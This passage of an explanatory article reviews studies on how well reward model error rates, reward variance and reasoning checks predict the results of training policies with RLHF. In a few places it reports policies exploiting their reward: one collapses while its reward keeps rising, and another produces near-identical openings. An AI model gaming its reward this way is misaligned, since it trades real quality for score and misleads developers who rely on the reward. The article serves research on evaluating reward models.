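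The theorem assumes exact gradients and extremely small training steps. There is also a proof, for a simpler kind of policy in which every output has its own adjustable parameter, that a perfectly accurate reward model can train the policy arbitrarily more slowly than an almost completely inaccurate one. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so this result does not mean that accuracy is harmful.

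In their main experiment, the researchers used ArmoRM, a high-quality reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs and built a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The sixth was 100% accurate but had a reward variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. It raised the true reward of a 2.8-billion-parameter policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. Across the six models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs.

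That contrast depends on the artificial sixth model. The other five rank in the same order by reward variance and by accuracy on the policy's outputs, so comparing them cannot show which property mattered. A second experiment, with four public reward models, is more informative. Training with RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest variance, increased the model's own reward score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with it. The best reward model also differed between policies.

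Some errors can even speed up training. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy that could produce an excellent output worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and others worth −1. When the mediocre output was much more likely at the start, training on the true rewards got stuck on it. Wrongly scoring it −1 led the policy directly to the excellent output. They saw a similar effect when they trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one.

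### How well error rates predict training results

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same preference data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes. For each of the 90 pairs, they compared the gain from optimising the substitute with the gain from optimising the true reward. The rank correlation between the substitute's accuracy and this relative gain was 0.75 for picking the best of several outputs and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

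These correlations may be higher than a developer should expect. All ten reward models started from the same language model and differed mainly in the number of reversed labels, whereas public reward models differ in many other ways.

Wen and colleagues also analyse an ideal case in which the error rate alone determines the result. Each score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with standard deviations σ_r and σ. On average, the share of any gain in score that is real is then σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ²). The error rate is arctan(σ/σ_r)/π, so this share equals

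cos²(π × error rate).

If a reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is 65% of the gain in score at an error rate of 20%, 35% at 30% and 10% at 40%. Quality then keeps rising with the score, only more slowly. Some combinations of true and substitute reward in the experiment followed this pattern. With another choice of true reward, quality eventually fell for nearly every substitute, which independent noise of this kind cannot explain.

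*RewardBench 2* reports a similar difference between selection and training on a larger scale. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 outputs, their benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the results on other tasks. The study also used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy with PPO. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but policies trained with reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 performed about equally well. The study uses each run's best checkpoint, which may hide differences in how soon overoptimisation begins.

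Results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages, even if the reward model had a top benchmark score. The lineages were quite close, since the mismatched reward models came from Llama 3.1 Instruct and the policy from Tulu 3, which both descend from the Llama 3.1 base model. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

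Other studies report weaker correlations. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models recognise the output that suits a particular user. Accuracy on this benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with downstream results for picking the best of 16 outputs and 0.37 for PPO. Two rival benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor, but the correlations come from only six reward models and a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

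Shang and colleagues used 13 reward models to train four policies. The correlation between reward model accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative for some policies.

Two reward models with almost the same error rate can have opposite effects on the policies trained with them. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward rose steadily. RRM-32B more often gave a poor reason for a correct choice. On HelpSteer3, its reasoning did not match a reference explanation for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

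The October 2026 study *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found that the more accurate type of judge usually trained the worse policy. It compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. Each judge chose between two stories written by the current policy, and training made the policy more likely to produce the chosen one. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons the immediate judges trained the policy with the higher peak rating. Their average lead was 126 Elo points, a win rate of about 67% on the standard Elo scale. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in five of the eight comparisons.

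The pattern also appeared between two checkpoints of the same reasoning judge. Training with the earlier checkpoint, which was 79.2% accurate, produced a better policy than training with the later one, which was 82.3% accurate.

The ratings came from a learned evaluator rather than people. It also answered immediately and had supplied the judges' training labels, so it may have favoured policies trained by judges like itself. When a different language model compared the two kinds of policy, it preferred those trained by immediate judges in 42 of 80 cases (52.5%, 95% interval 41.7% to 63.1%), which is inconclusive. High ratings also did not rule out exploitation. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from the immediate judge's best policy began with the same line.

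### Why the error rate is still worth measuring

Accuracy can still matter when its correlation with policy performance is low among good reward models. In *R-Align*, most accuracies on HelpSteer3 were between 73% and 76%, so other differences between the models could easily outweigh accuracy. RRM-32B also had a large influence on the correlation between HelpSteer3 accuracy and the average performance of the trained policies, which was 0.37 across all the models but is about 0.81 in the published results for the other six.

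Accuracy matters when judges differ more widely in how accurate they are. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, untrained judges with 4 billion parameters were right only about 60% of the time. With the untrained immediate judge, the policy peaked at 476 Elo points, compared with 961 with the trained one. Among reasoning judges, the trained judge also led to a higher peak, but its policy then declined and finished slightly behind the untrained judge's policy.

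Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for picking the best of several outputs. They also note that more accurate models are usually less prone to exploitation in reinforcement learning.

The error rate is also far easier to measure than the result of training. A few hundred labels are usually enough, and the same labels can be used for every reward model. Shang and colleagues had to train policies 156 times to compare 13 reward models on four starting policies, with three runs for each combination. A developer can use the error rate to discard the weakest reward models and then train policies only with the rest.

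### Measurements that improve the prediction

Reward variance is the easiest measure to add because it needs no human labels. The developer generates several outputs per prompt with the policy, puts the reward models' scores on a common scale and calculates the variance. In Razin and colleagues' main experiment, an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94 with the gain in true reward, compared with 0.83 for variance alone. The experiment included only six reward models, so it supports checking both measures but not any particular way of combining them.

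A second option is to ignore errors that are unlikely to affect training. Shang and colleagues don't count a wrong ranking if the reward model scores the rejected output below the policy's average, because training will usually make that output rarer anyway. This adjusted accuracy typically predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, though its correlation also stayed below 0.4. Giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help.

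How well accuracy predicts results also depends on which pairs of outputs are in the test. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted PPO results better when the test compared top-ranked outputs with middling ones, while comparing middling outputs with poor ones gave better predictions for picking the best of several outputs. Taking the test outputs from the policy's own model did not consistently improve the predictions.

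Using five outputs per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for picking the best output and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. These gains are small compared with the variation between test sets. With a fixed labelling budget, extra outputs gave no significant advantage for PPO.

For generative reward models, a developer can also check the reasoning. Lai and colleagues counted a choice as correct only if its explanation also matched the reference, which raised accuracy's correlation with training results from 0.22–0.38 to 0.92–0.96. Without RRM-32B, the improvement on HelpSteer3 is much smaller, from about 0.81 to 0.90. The check is still useful because it would have identified the one reward model that made the policy collapse. It depends on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches.

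None of these measures directly tests whether people like the outputs that the reward model scores highest. A developer can test this by generating 16 outputs for each of several hundred prompts and asking raters to compare the highest-scoring one with a randomly chosen output for the same prompt. In the toy example with ten answers, the output chosen by the reward model with 20% errors would lose every such comparison. Repeating the test with 4, 16 and 64 outputs would show whether stronger selection still helps. Training may change a policy's outputs more than this selection does, so the last few candidate reward models also need short training runs, with people comparing the resulting policies.
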